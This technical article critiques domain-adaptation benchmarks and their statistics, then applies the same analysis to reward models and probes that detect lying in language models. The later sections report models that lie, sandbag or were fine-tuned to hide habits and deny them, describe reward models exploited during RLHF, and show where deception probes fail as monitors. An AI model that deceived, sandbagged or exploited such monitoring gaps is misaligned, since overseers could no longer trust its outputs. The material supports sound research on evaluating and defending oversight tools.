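### SKADA-Bench on simulated shifts

On the simulated covariate shift in SKADA-Bench, logistic regression has the most to gain, with a source-only accuracy of 80% and a ceiling of 91%. Weights from two density estimates raise its accuracy to 88% and 89%, and kernel mean matching raises it to 84%. Three other reweighting methods leave it within a point of 80%, and one that uses a domain classifier lowers it to 55%. Poorly estimated weights can therefore do far more damage than the shift itself, even in a simulation with only two input features and a true covariate shift.

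Lalou and colleagues based their main comparison on a support vector machine, which already scores 88% without correction, against a ceiling of 92%. Reweighting gives scores between 85% and 89%. The best weighting method closes only a quarter of the four-point gap, so closing it fully may require target labels.

Mapping methods, which move source examples until they resemble target examples, lower the accuracy on this shift to between 71% and 78%. The example with two kinds of input suggests why. Easy inputs make up 90% of the source and 20% of the target, so a mapping that matches the two distributions has to move many easy examples to where the hard ones are. Those examples keep their old labels, which may be wrong there.

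On simulated conditional shift, the order is reversed. Mapping methods raise accuracy from 66% to between 76% and 82%, against a ceiling of 82%, and Lalou and colleagues report these gains as significant. Reweighting gives between 64% and 71%. A method's gain on one kind of shift therefore doesn't predict its gain on another, and a developer without target labels often doesn't know which kind a real source-target pair contains.

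### SKADA-Bench on real datasets

The table gives accuracies in percent for the source-only classifier and the ceiling, and each method's change from the source-only score in percentage points. Apart from the choice of scorer, all the methods' settings were chosen without target labels. KLIEP estimates weights directly by making the weighted source resemble the target. Transfer component analysis searches for features whose distributions are similar in the two domains.

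| | Office31 | Office Home | MNIST/USPS | 20 Newsgroups | Amazon | Mushrooms | Phishing | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 65 | 56 | 54 | 59 | 70 | 72 | 91 | 55 |
| Ceiling | 89 | 80 | 96 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 97 | 64 |
| **Reweighting** | | | | | | | | |
| Domain classifier | −2 | −2 | −4 | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0 | +1 |
| KLIEP | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kernel mean matching | −1 | −2 | −2 | +11 | −13 | +2 | 0 | −3 |
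| Gaussian densities | −43 | −12 | −43 | −5 | −15 | −21 | −45 | −30 |
| **Mapping** | | | | | | | | |
| CORAL | 0 | +1 | +8 | +14 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +7 |
| Linear optimal transport | +1 | +1 | +10 | +23 | 0 | +4 | 0 | +6 |
| Entropic optimal transport | −1 | +2 | +6 | +24 | −8 | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| **Subspace** | | | | | | | | |
| Subspace alignment | 0 | +1 | +2 | +29 | −3 | +6 | −2 | −2 |
| Joint principal components | −3 | −8 | −3 | +18 | −1 | +6 | −1 | −1 |
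| Transfer component analysis | −61 | −54 | −47 | +2 | −9 | −23 | −43 | −29 |

The seven reweighting methods in SKADA-Bench score above the source-only classifier in seven of 56 combinations of method and dataset, and below it in 26. The six mapping methods score above it in 23 of 46 combinations and below it in 16. The four subspace methods score above it in eight of 32 and below it in 23. These counts are based on scores rounded to whole points and don't reflect the size of each difference.

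KLIEP barely changes any score. Lalou and colleagues explain that tuning often selects nearly equal weights, which makes reweighting almost the same as no correction. They count this as robustness to negative transfer, but it also means that KLIEP barely improves on the uncorrected classifier.

The Gaussian method, which assumes that the inputs in each domain are normally distributed, was among the best on both the simulated covariate shift and the version with logistic regression. On the real datasets, which have 30 to 253 features, it fell to about chance on the digits and the brain signals. A ratio of two fitted densities can vary enormously in that many dimensions, so a few examples probably had nearly all the weight, though the benchmark does not report effective sample sizes.

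None of the 20 methods without deep learning beats the source-only classifier on the Amazon reviews. The ceiling is only 3 points above that classifier's score, while a correction can lower the score by up to 15 points. Lalou and colleagues attribute the negative transfer with mapping methods to differences in class proportions between product categories. Tuning without target labels accounts for 9 of the 13 points lost with kernel mean matching.

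Correction succeeds most clearly on 20 Newsgroups, where two mapping methods not shown in the table reach 97% against a source-only score of 59%. One uses class labels in optimal transport, and the other shifts and rescales the features. The same two methods lose 2 and 7 points on the Amazon reviews, so it would be misleading to say that they work on text in general.

Lalou and colleagues recommend linear optimal transport, CORAL, subspace alignment and joint principal components as safe defaults. They say these are most of the methods that rank significantly better on average than the source-only classifier. The results support recommending the first two, which score at least as well as that classifier on every dataset in the table. Joint principal components scores worse on six of the eight, and its average gain of 0.9 points becomes a loss of 1.6 without 20 Newsgroups. Part of this may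 be due to an inconsistency in the results, since its scores per shift on Office Home average 56%, not the 48% in the table.

#### Opposite effects in the two directions

Mushrooms has two shifts. Entropic optimal transport raises accuracy from 67% to 82% on the shift from enlarging to tapering stalks, but lowers it from 77% to 67% in the other direction. The published gain of 3 points is the average of the two, so it doesn't show that accuracy fell on one of them.

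Subspace alignment does the opposite, losing 14 points in the first direction and gaining 9 in the second. Its scores in the two directions average 70%, but the main table gives 78%. Readers can find this discrepancy only because Lalou and colleagues published the results for each shift.

Deep methods can also make results worse. DANN gains 5 points on the digits but loses 13 on the brain signals, where each person has few recordings. Lalou and colleagues ran only one outer split for the deep methods, so they did not test these differences for significance.

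### The same methods on words and pictures

Negative transfer was already visible in 2015 experiments by Sun and colleagues. On four shifts between kinds of product review, classifiers averaged 76.7% accuracy without adaptation. Three adaptation methods of the time did worse than no adaptation on all four shifts. Transfer component analysis averaged 63.0%, and two methods that interpolate between the main directions of variation in the source and the target averaged 69.6% and 71.7%.

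On the object pictures, transfer component analysis beat no adaptation by 7.9 points and the better of the other two methods beat it by 5.6 when training used few source pictures. Sun and colleagues also tested both methods, along with subspace alignment, on another set of pictures with features from a pretrained network, and all three scored below no adaptation on all six shifts. A published gain is therefore specific to its combination of method, features and data, and new features require a new source-only comparison.

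Kernel mean matching also had different results on reviews in two experiments. In 2015 it gained 1.1 points on average, with no loss on any of the four shifts, but in SKADA-Bench it lost 13 points. The two experiments used different classes and different features. The 2015 experiment used counts of 400 words, while SKADA-Bench used features from a language model.

### Weighting in a learned representation

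A more recent approach tries to keep irrelevant changes out of the importance weights. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first train a network on source labels to compress each input into a few features. They then estimate density ratios for those features and use these ratios as weights when training the final classifier.

A simple model from the paper illustrates how much this can save. Each input feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source, and the target multiplies its density by 1 + τ(2x − 1), where τ sets the strength of the change. Each such feature divides the effective sample size by 1 + τ²/3. With τ = 0.9, that is a factor of 1.27 for one feature and about 11 for ten, which would reduce 1,000 examples to about 92. If those ten features are irrelevant to the label, the loss of precision brings no benefit. Jiao and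 colleagues prove that, in this model, the excess loss from weighting on the original inputs grows by the same factor in large samples.

Their experiments include a suitable control, a classifier trained on the same learned features without weights. The table gives target accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | No weights | Weights from the original inputs | Weights from the learned features |
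|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (simulated) | 95.2 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| Moon (simulated) | 84.8 | 81.6 | 91.1 |
| Blood | 63.0 | 66.0 | 74.4 |
| Breast cancer | 90.6 | 90.6 | 92.2 |
| Haberman | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Office-Caltech | 66.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 |

Weighting on the learned features does best on all six datasets, but some of the gains are tiny. The breast cancer scores are consistent with a test set of 64 cases, where one case would change the score by 1.6 points. The Haberman scores are consistent with a test set of 30, where one case would change the score by 3.3 points.

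Office-Caltech is the collection of object pictures in the matrix above. Jiao and colleagues note that differences between its domains do not by themselves establish covariate shift, and that it has ten classes, while their theory covers two. A gain on these pictures is evidence that the procedure can help, but not that it corrected a covariate shift.

Whether the network is pretrained or trained from scratch matters more than the weights. With networks trained from scratch, the method beat plain training on all ten shifts tested, but plain training was very weak there, scoring 11.9% on Amazon → webcam, close to chance for ten classes. With pretrained networks, the method did worse than plain training on five of the six single-source shifts, and averaged 72.5% against 82.8%. It also did worse on three of the four shifts with several sources.

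These last comparisons are not well controlled, because plain training and the other baselines came from a separate software library. The test sets also seem to differ, since the scores on DSLR pictures are consistent with 32 test images for the proposed method but, with a few exceptions, 31 for the baselines. One exception is the 91.5% for plain training on the only multi-source shift where the method won. That score matches 54 correct out of 59, the apparent size of the webcam test set, so the table may have swapped two entries.

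### Tests over many shifts

The paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences between two methods by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of the gains and of the losses separately. For CORAL in the transfer matrix, the three losses have ranks 1, 2 and 5, which add up to 8. If gains and losses were equally likely and all twelve differences were independent, a sum of 8 or less for either the gains or the losses would occur about 1.2% of the time. The gain would therefore be statistically significant, but this would not show that CORAL is safe on Amazon → DSLR.

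The twelve shifts share four domains, however, so their gains are not independent. Leaving out one domain at a time gives an average gain of 11.3 points without Caltech, 10.5 without Amazon, 6.8 without DSLR and 2.4 without the webcam. The jackknife, which turns the spread of these four averages into a standard error, gives about 6.1 points, compared with 2.8 if the twelve gains were independent. This estimate is rough because there are only four domains, but with a standard error that large, the average gain of 7.7 points is no longer clearly different from zero.

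Repeated splits of one source-target pair add no evidence about other pairs. The standard deviation over splits, which many tables print after a ± sign, measures only variation within that pair.

Correlation between gains can make a p-value much too small. Suppose a method has no effect on average and an experimenter collects 60 gains from twelve shifts and five splits, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two. The standard error of the mean is then √(1 + 59 × 0.3) ≈ 4.3 times what it would be if the gains were independent. A test for independent values at the 5% level would therefore report a significant effect about 65% of the time. Testing one average per shift, which leaves twelve values, would only reduce this to about 50%, because averaging removes the noise between splits but not what the shifts have in common.

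Averaging within each independent unit before testing fixes this. In the brain-signal data, each person is a unit. CORAL improves results for eight of the nine people and ties for one, so the Wilcoxon test with the tie dropped gives p = 2/2⁸ = 0.008. With four independent units, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, however large the gains are. An experimenter with four domains should therefore report the individual gains and collect more domains rather than run more splits.

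Testing many comparisons requires a further correction. SKADA-Bench has 153 usable combinations of method and real dataset, and Lalou and colleagues test each at the 0.05 level. If no method had any effect, about eight of the 153 would appear significant even with valid p-values. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0003. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/153, the next with 0.05/152 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

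A dataset with two shifts and five splits has only ten pairs of scores, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002. No result on Mushrooms, Phishing or MNIST/USPS could pass either correction unless other tests had smaller p-values. Gains and losses on these datasets can still be large, which is another reason to publish the differences and not just which ones are significant.

### What to demand of a results table

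- Every source-target pair in both directions, or the rule that excluded some of them.
- A source-only score and a ceiling from the same type of classifier, with the same inputs and tuning effort.
- The number of source and test examples for each shift and, for weighting methods, the effective sample size.
- The gain or loss on each shift with a paired interval, and the number and size of the losses.
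- Evidence for the kind of shift that the method assumes.
- Tests that count independent domains, people or devices, with the number of comparisons stated.

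## A worked case: reward models and lie-detection probes

Developers also use classifiers to judge language models. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and it can act as a classifier by picking the better of two responses to the same instruction. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, whose input is a language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. For instance, researchers train probes to detect whether a model is lying.

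Both kinds of classifier are meant to work under shifts that nobody can test directly. A developer may want a reward model for tasks too hard for people to check, or a probe for a capable model that conceals its own goals, but has no labelled examples from either setting. The available evidence comes from shifts between domains that people can label.

### Elicitation and differential elicitation

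Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 such shifts for reward models. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-30B on comparisons from one dataset and tested it on another. Most of the shifts are "extreme": the source and target are very different, as in the shift from Python problems to US history. The others are "probing" shifts, each designed to expose a particular mistake. In one, the better response is always the shorter one in the source and the longer one in the target.

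They measure results with two ratios:

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S and T are both accuracies on the target distribution. S is for the reward model trained on the source, and T is for one trained on the target, which serves as the ceiling. Z is the accuracy of a zero-shot baseline, which picks the response with the higher probability under the language model, without any training on comparisons.

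If S = 0.70, Z = 0.40 and T = 0.95, elicitation is 0.74, so the reward model gets about three quarters of the accuracy that target training would give it. Differential elicitation, the part of this that the baseline did not already provide, is 0.32. A reward model that matched the ceiling of 0.95 would have a differential elicitation of (0.95 − 0.40) / 0.95 = 0.58.

Subtracting the baseline matters because the baseline is often accurate. After training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B reached an elicitation of 87% on US history. This does not show that the model learned what makes a response good in general, because reward models trained on Python were right only 42% of the time when the instruction asked for a wrong answer. Averaged over the shifts, the fine-tuned models agreed with the zero-shot baseline on 70% of target examples, slightly more than the 66% they judged correctly.

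### Why guessing can score above zero

A differential elicitation of zero means the reward model did as well as the baseline, whose accuracy may be far from chance. Random guessing averages −0.24 on the extreme shifts and +0.08 on the probing ones. With a ceiling of about 0.95, these figures imply average baseline accuracies of about 73% and 42%. The better response is usually the more probable text on the extreme shifts, but in many probing shifts it is the less probable one, so the baseline falls below chance. In the example with Z = 0.40, guessing would score 0.11.

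Mass mean shift is the best of the seven methods that Clymer and colleagues tested. It averages the activations for good and for bad responses, and classifies new responses by the direction between the two averages. Its average over the 15 shifts they kept for their benchmark is 12%, compared with 48% for matching the ceiling on every shift. But on six of them it is close to or below chance. The table shows the two shifts on which mass mean shift gains most over standard fine-tuning, followed by those six. "General" is a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions.

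| Shift | Fine-tuning | Mass mean shift | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short → long responses | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| General → sycophancy | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Low → high quality | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| General → requests for wrong answers | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.36 |
| Maths → persuasive comments | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| General → common misconceptions | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| General → survival influence | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
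| General → rewards for disobeying | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last two columns have to be read together. When the instruction asks for a wrong answer, mass mean shift scores only slightly below zero but 0.44 below guessing, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 10%. The reward model nearly always prefers the correct answer despite the instruction.

Mass mean shift scores 0.63 on short → long responses, the highest score of any method on any of the 15 shifts. This is misleading because guessing scores 0.52 there. Mass mean shift is only 0.11 above that, an accuracy of about 60%. For guessing to score 0.52, the baseline must be wrong almost every time, and the fine-tuned model, which had learned to prefer short responses, does no better than the baseline.

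Unreliable labels can also cause a low score. The persuasive comments are from an online debating forum, and the label depends on which comment got more votes. A student who checked a sample agreed with 14 of 23 labels, so chance-level performance on this dataset is weak evidence of failed transfer.

### Selecting shifts by one method's failures

Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 benchmark shifts for diversity and because standard fine-tuning generalised poorly on them. On these shifts, mass mean shift scores 12% and fine-tuning scores 4%. Across all the extreme shifts, both score 0.07.

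Selection alone can produce a lead of this kind. Suppose methods A and B are equally good on average, their scores vary equally between shifts, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7. If an experimenter keeps shifts on which A scores 10 points below its average, B will score about 7 points below its average on them and so lead by about 3 points. Selecting by B's failures instead would give A the same lead. This happens because poor scores are partly due to difficulty, which affects both methods, and partly due to weaknesses and bad luck that affect only one.

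Nearly all of mass mean shift's lead in GENIES comes from the first two rows of the table. On the other 13 shifts, both methods average about 0.10. The published per-shift scores average about 14.5% and 8%, which doesn't match the 12% and 4% in the summary, but the lead is similar in size. Mass mean shift also leads by 0.14 to 0.09 on the probing family, which Clymer and colleagues did not select based on where fine-tuning failed. However, they list 19 probing shifts, and the two rows alone would produce that 0.05 lead when averaged over 19 shifts.

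The choice of source matters just as much. Fine-tuning on general data gets about 42% on the sycophancy comparisons, but fine-tuning on visual puzzles gets 94% on the same target. A benchmark that included the second shift instead of the first would make fine-tuning look much better.

Selecting hard shifts is reasonable for a benchmark meant to leave room for improvement, but the selection criterion should not involve any of the methods being compared. The gap between the zero-shot baseline and the ceiling would be a suitable criterion, because noise in either affects all methods equally. If the criterion does involve a compared method, the results on all 69 shifts should be reported alongside those on the 15 selected shifts.

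### Probes for truth and for lies

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model, to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. One trained on definitional statements, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements.

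Transfer failed on two further datasets, with AUROC of about 0.55. One contains sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again after adding a short biography of an expert who favoured some answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. Some of these switches may be sincere, because an expert's opinion is evidence.

The other dataset inverts expectations by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie. This is close to swapping the labels "cat" and "dog". A probe for literal truth would score near 0 on this dataset and a probe for breaking the user's expectations would score near 1, so a score of 0.55 fits neither. In the opposite direction, the probe trained on inverted expectations scores about 0.28 on ordinary statements. It ranks them mostly the wrong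 way round, so in an average over shifts it would count as worse than no probe, even though reversing its output would give 0.72.

A single probe trained on all the domains together does well on each of them. This target-trained ceiling shows that one linear direction can work for all these domains, but Ying and colleagues warn that a new kind of deception may still evade a broadly trained probe.

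They also found a measure that almost perfectly predicts how well a probe transfers, with R² of 0.98. For probe directions a and b, it is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the target data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target inputs. A source-trained probe therefore transfers well when its scores agree with those of a target-trained probe. That helps explain failures after the fact, but computing it requires a target-trained probe and so requires target labels.

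#### Perfect transfer with one template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history), with 12 facts per subject, and tested it on the other two. AUROC was 1.0 on all six shifts. But every lie came from a prompt with the same role-play template, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The probe could have recognised the template rather than the lying, much as classifiers could recognise the recording time in the gas sensor data.

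The six perfect scores are therefore evidence only about a change of subject. Nyoma notes this and also tested a second format, a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. When training and test lies came from different formats, mean AUROC was 0.873 within the same family of models and 0.821 between families. The probes still detected lies across formats, but no longer perfectly.

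Prompt length may explain part of what remains, because lying prompts are longer than honest ones. Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length and repeated the transfer between families. AUROC remained high for two of the three families, at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost zero. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the padding, so the experiment can't show whether length had been helping the probe.

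#### From role-play to other kinds of deception

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on deception in role-play and applied it to three other settings. Two are stages of an insider-trading scenario, in which a model reports on a trade and is later asked to confirm its account. In the third, sandbagging, a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

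The probe trained on role-play had an AUROC of 0.874 on the insider-trading confirmations, 0.706 on the insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the targets scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The activations thus contained information about deception, but the direction learned from role-play missed much of it.

Yoo and Skapars then asked whether role-play data could have produced a better direction. They split the activations into their main directions of variation and searched for a small subset on which a source-trained probe worked well in the target. With 8 to 15 of these directions, AUROC rose by 0.22 on the reports and 0.23 on sandbagging. Because the search used target labels, it serves as an upper reference rather than a usable method.

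They also tried a version without target labels. For each direction, a language model read the highest- and lowest-scoring examples, described how they differed and rated how likely that difference was to carry over to other settings. Keeping the 19 best-rated directions raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the reports but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

#### Moving the failure

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on each of six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on all six. Probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the other five, and six of the 30 shifts had an AUROC below 0.5. Probes trained on all the datasets except the target averaged 0.850 on the target. Broader training data therefore helps with an unseen kind of lie, but performance remains below that of probes trained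 on the target dataset itself.

The next table gives AUROC for three detectors, none of which was trained on any of the table's five datasets. Two are probes trained by the same recipe on statements made under honest and deceptive instructions, but they use activations from different layers of the 80-layer network. The third uses no labelled lies. It takes the difference between the model's average activations when it plays deceptive roles and when it plays honest ones.

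| Kind of lie | Probe at layer 20 | Probe at layer 40 | Role-play direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Harmful questions, wrong choice | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Harmful questions, denied knowledge | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Instructed deception | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Moving from layer 20 to layer 40 raises the mean by about 0.10 and fixes the worst failure, on denied knowledge. But the layer-40 probe fails on insider trading, where the layer-20 probe had worked well. Someone who chose the probe with the higher mean to monitor a trading system would get one that rates honest reports as more deceptive than lies.

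The role-play direction looks much better, with no score below 0.71, but wording alone can explain its 0.91 on denied knowledge. Of the 139 lies in that dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial would reach an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only responses with exactly the same wording, the score fell to 0.721, which is within the range that random directions reach. The gain also does not hold on Qwen2.5-72B, where the role-play direction transferred worse than single-dataset probes.

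A high AUROC can hide a failure, because AUROC measures ranking and does not depend on where the developer sets the alarm threshold. The layer-40 probe scores 0.94 on denied knowledge, but at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it catches none of the 139 lies. Pooling datasets can also hide a failure. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 0.722 for its best probe on two unfamiliar datasets together. Four of its five probes exceeded 0.95 on one of them, while the highest score on the other was 0.706.

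#### From prompted to trained lying

All of these models lied because a prompt or situation led them to. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared prompted lying with lying they had trained into models. They fine-tuned models to have a hidden habit, such as deliberately doing badly at maths in English, and to deny it when asked.

| Detector | Prompted lying | Trained lying |
|---|---|---|
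| Probe on the model's statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on its answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The figures are medians of balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so chance is 0.5. To find out what caused the drops, Cooney and colleagues also used a prompt, without fine-tuning, to make a model hide its belief about the user's gender. The first and third detectors were still near chance, so the new kind of lie is enough to make them fail. The "did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85, so its drop probably comes from the fine-tuning.

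A fourth detector, a language model that reads the suspect model's written reasoning, did much better on the trained liars, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours this detector. Selection also affected the comparison in GENIES, where it put fine-tuning at a disadvantage.

The filter was justified because a model that has come to believe its false statement is not lying. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that the models in seven earlier collections believed what they denied, so a detector's low score on those models could mean that the detector is poor or that the labels are wrong.

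### Why the worst case matters for reward models

A reward model's average accuracy is most informative when the responses it scores are chosen independently of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model's errors affect which responses it has to score. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used this way has to generalise well in the worst case, because the language model may learn to exploit its weaknesses.

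Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly, except that it scores one bad type, which makes up 1% of responses, above all the others. It still ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly. But if a language model writes 32 responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks one of the bad type is 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28%. With 500 responses, the same reward model picks a bad one more than 99% of the time.

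Reinforcement learning has a similar effect by making high-scoring responses more common. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound that depends mainly on the reward model's error on its own training distribution and a coefficient that amplifies this error. The coefficient grows as the language model moves towards responses that were rare in that distribution. If training raises the bad type from 1% to 50% of responses, its density ratio is 50, and the average error grows by the same factor. The bound assumes that every response the language model can now produce was possible in the reward model's training data, so it does not cover a wholly new kind of exploit.

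*HARVE* (2026) tested eight existing reward models on pairs of a good response and one designed to exploit the reward model. Their average accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%, but several fell below chance on particular exploits. One preferred the good response only 21% of the time when the other response had its hedges removed.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models could tell correct answers from incorrect ones by the same language model. The reward model internLM2-7B had an average accuracy of 60% over five subjects, with 73% in mathematics and 44% in coding. They also had reward models pick the best of up to 32 answers. In coding, the answers chosen by many reward models got worse as the number of candidates grew.

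The lowest score over a set of shifts is still an imperfect guide to the result of training, because an error does harm only if training can reach it and rewards it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors are harmless or even help, and proposes accuracy measures that weight each error by its likely harm. These measures usually predict the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can be weak. Unweighted benchmark scores can also be useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. For reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family.

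The most relevant target is therefore the set of responses that the language model produces during training, which doesn't exist when the developer first tests the reward model. The developer can sample new responses as training proceeds, have people label some of them and test the reward model again. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model with importance weights that favour responses typical of the current language model. This improved results in summarisation and chat. The method needs no new labels, but it can only reweight comparisons that people have already made.
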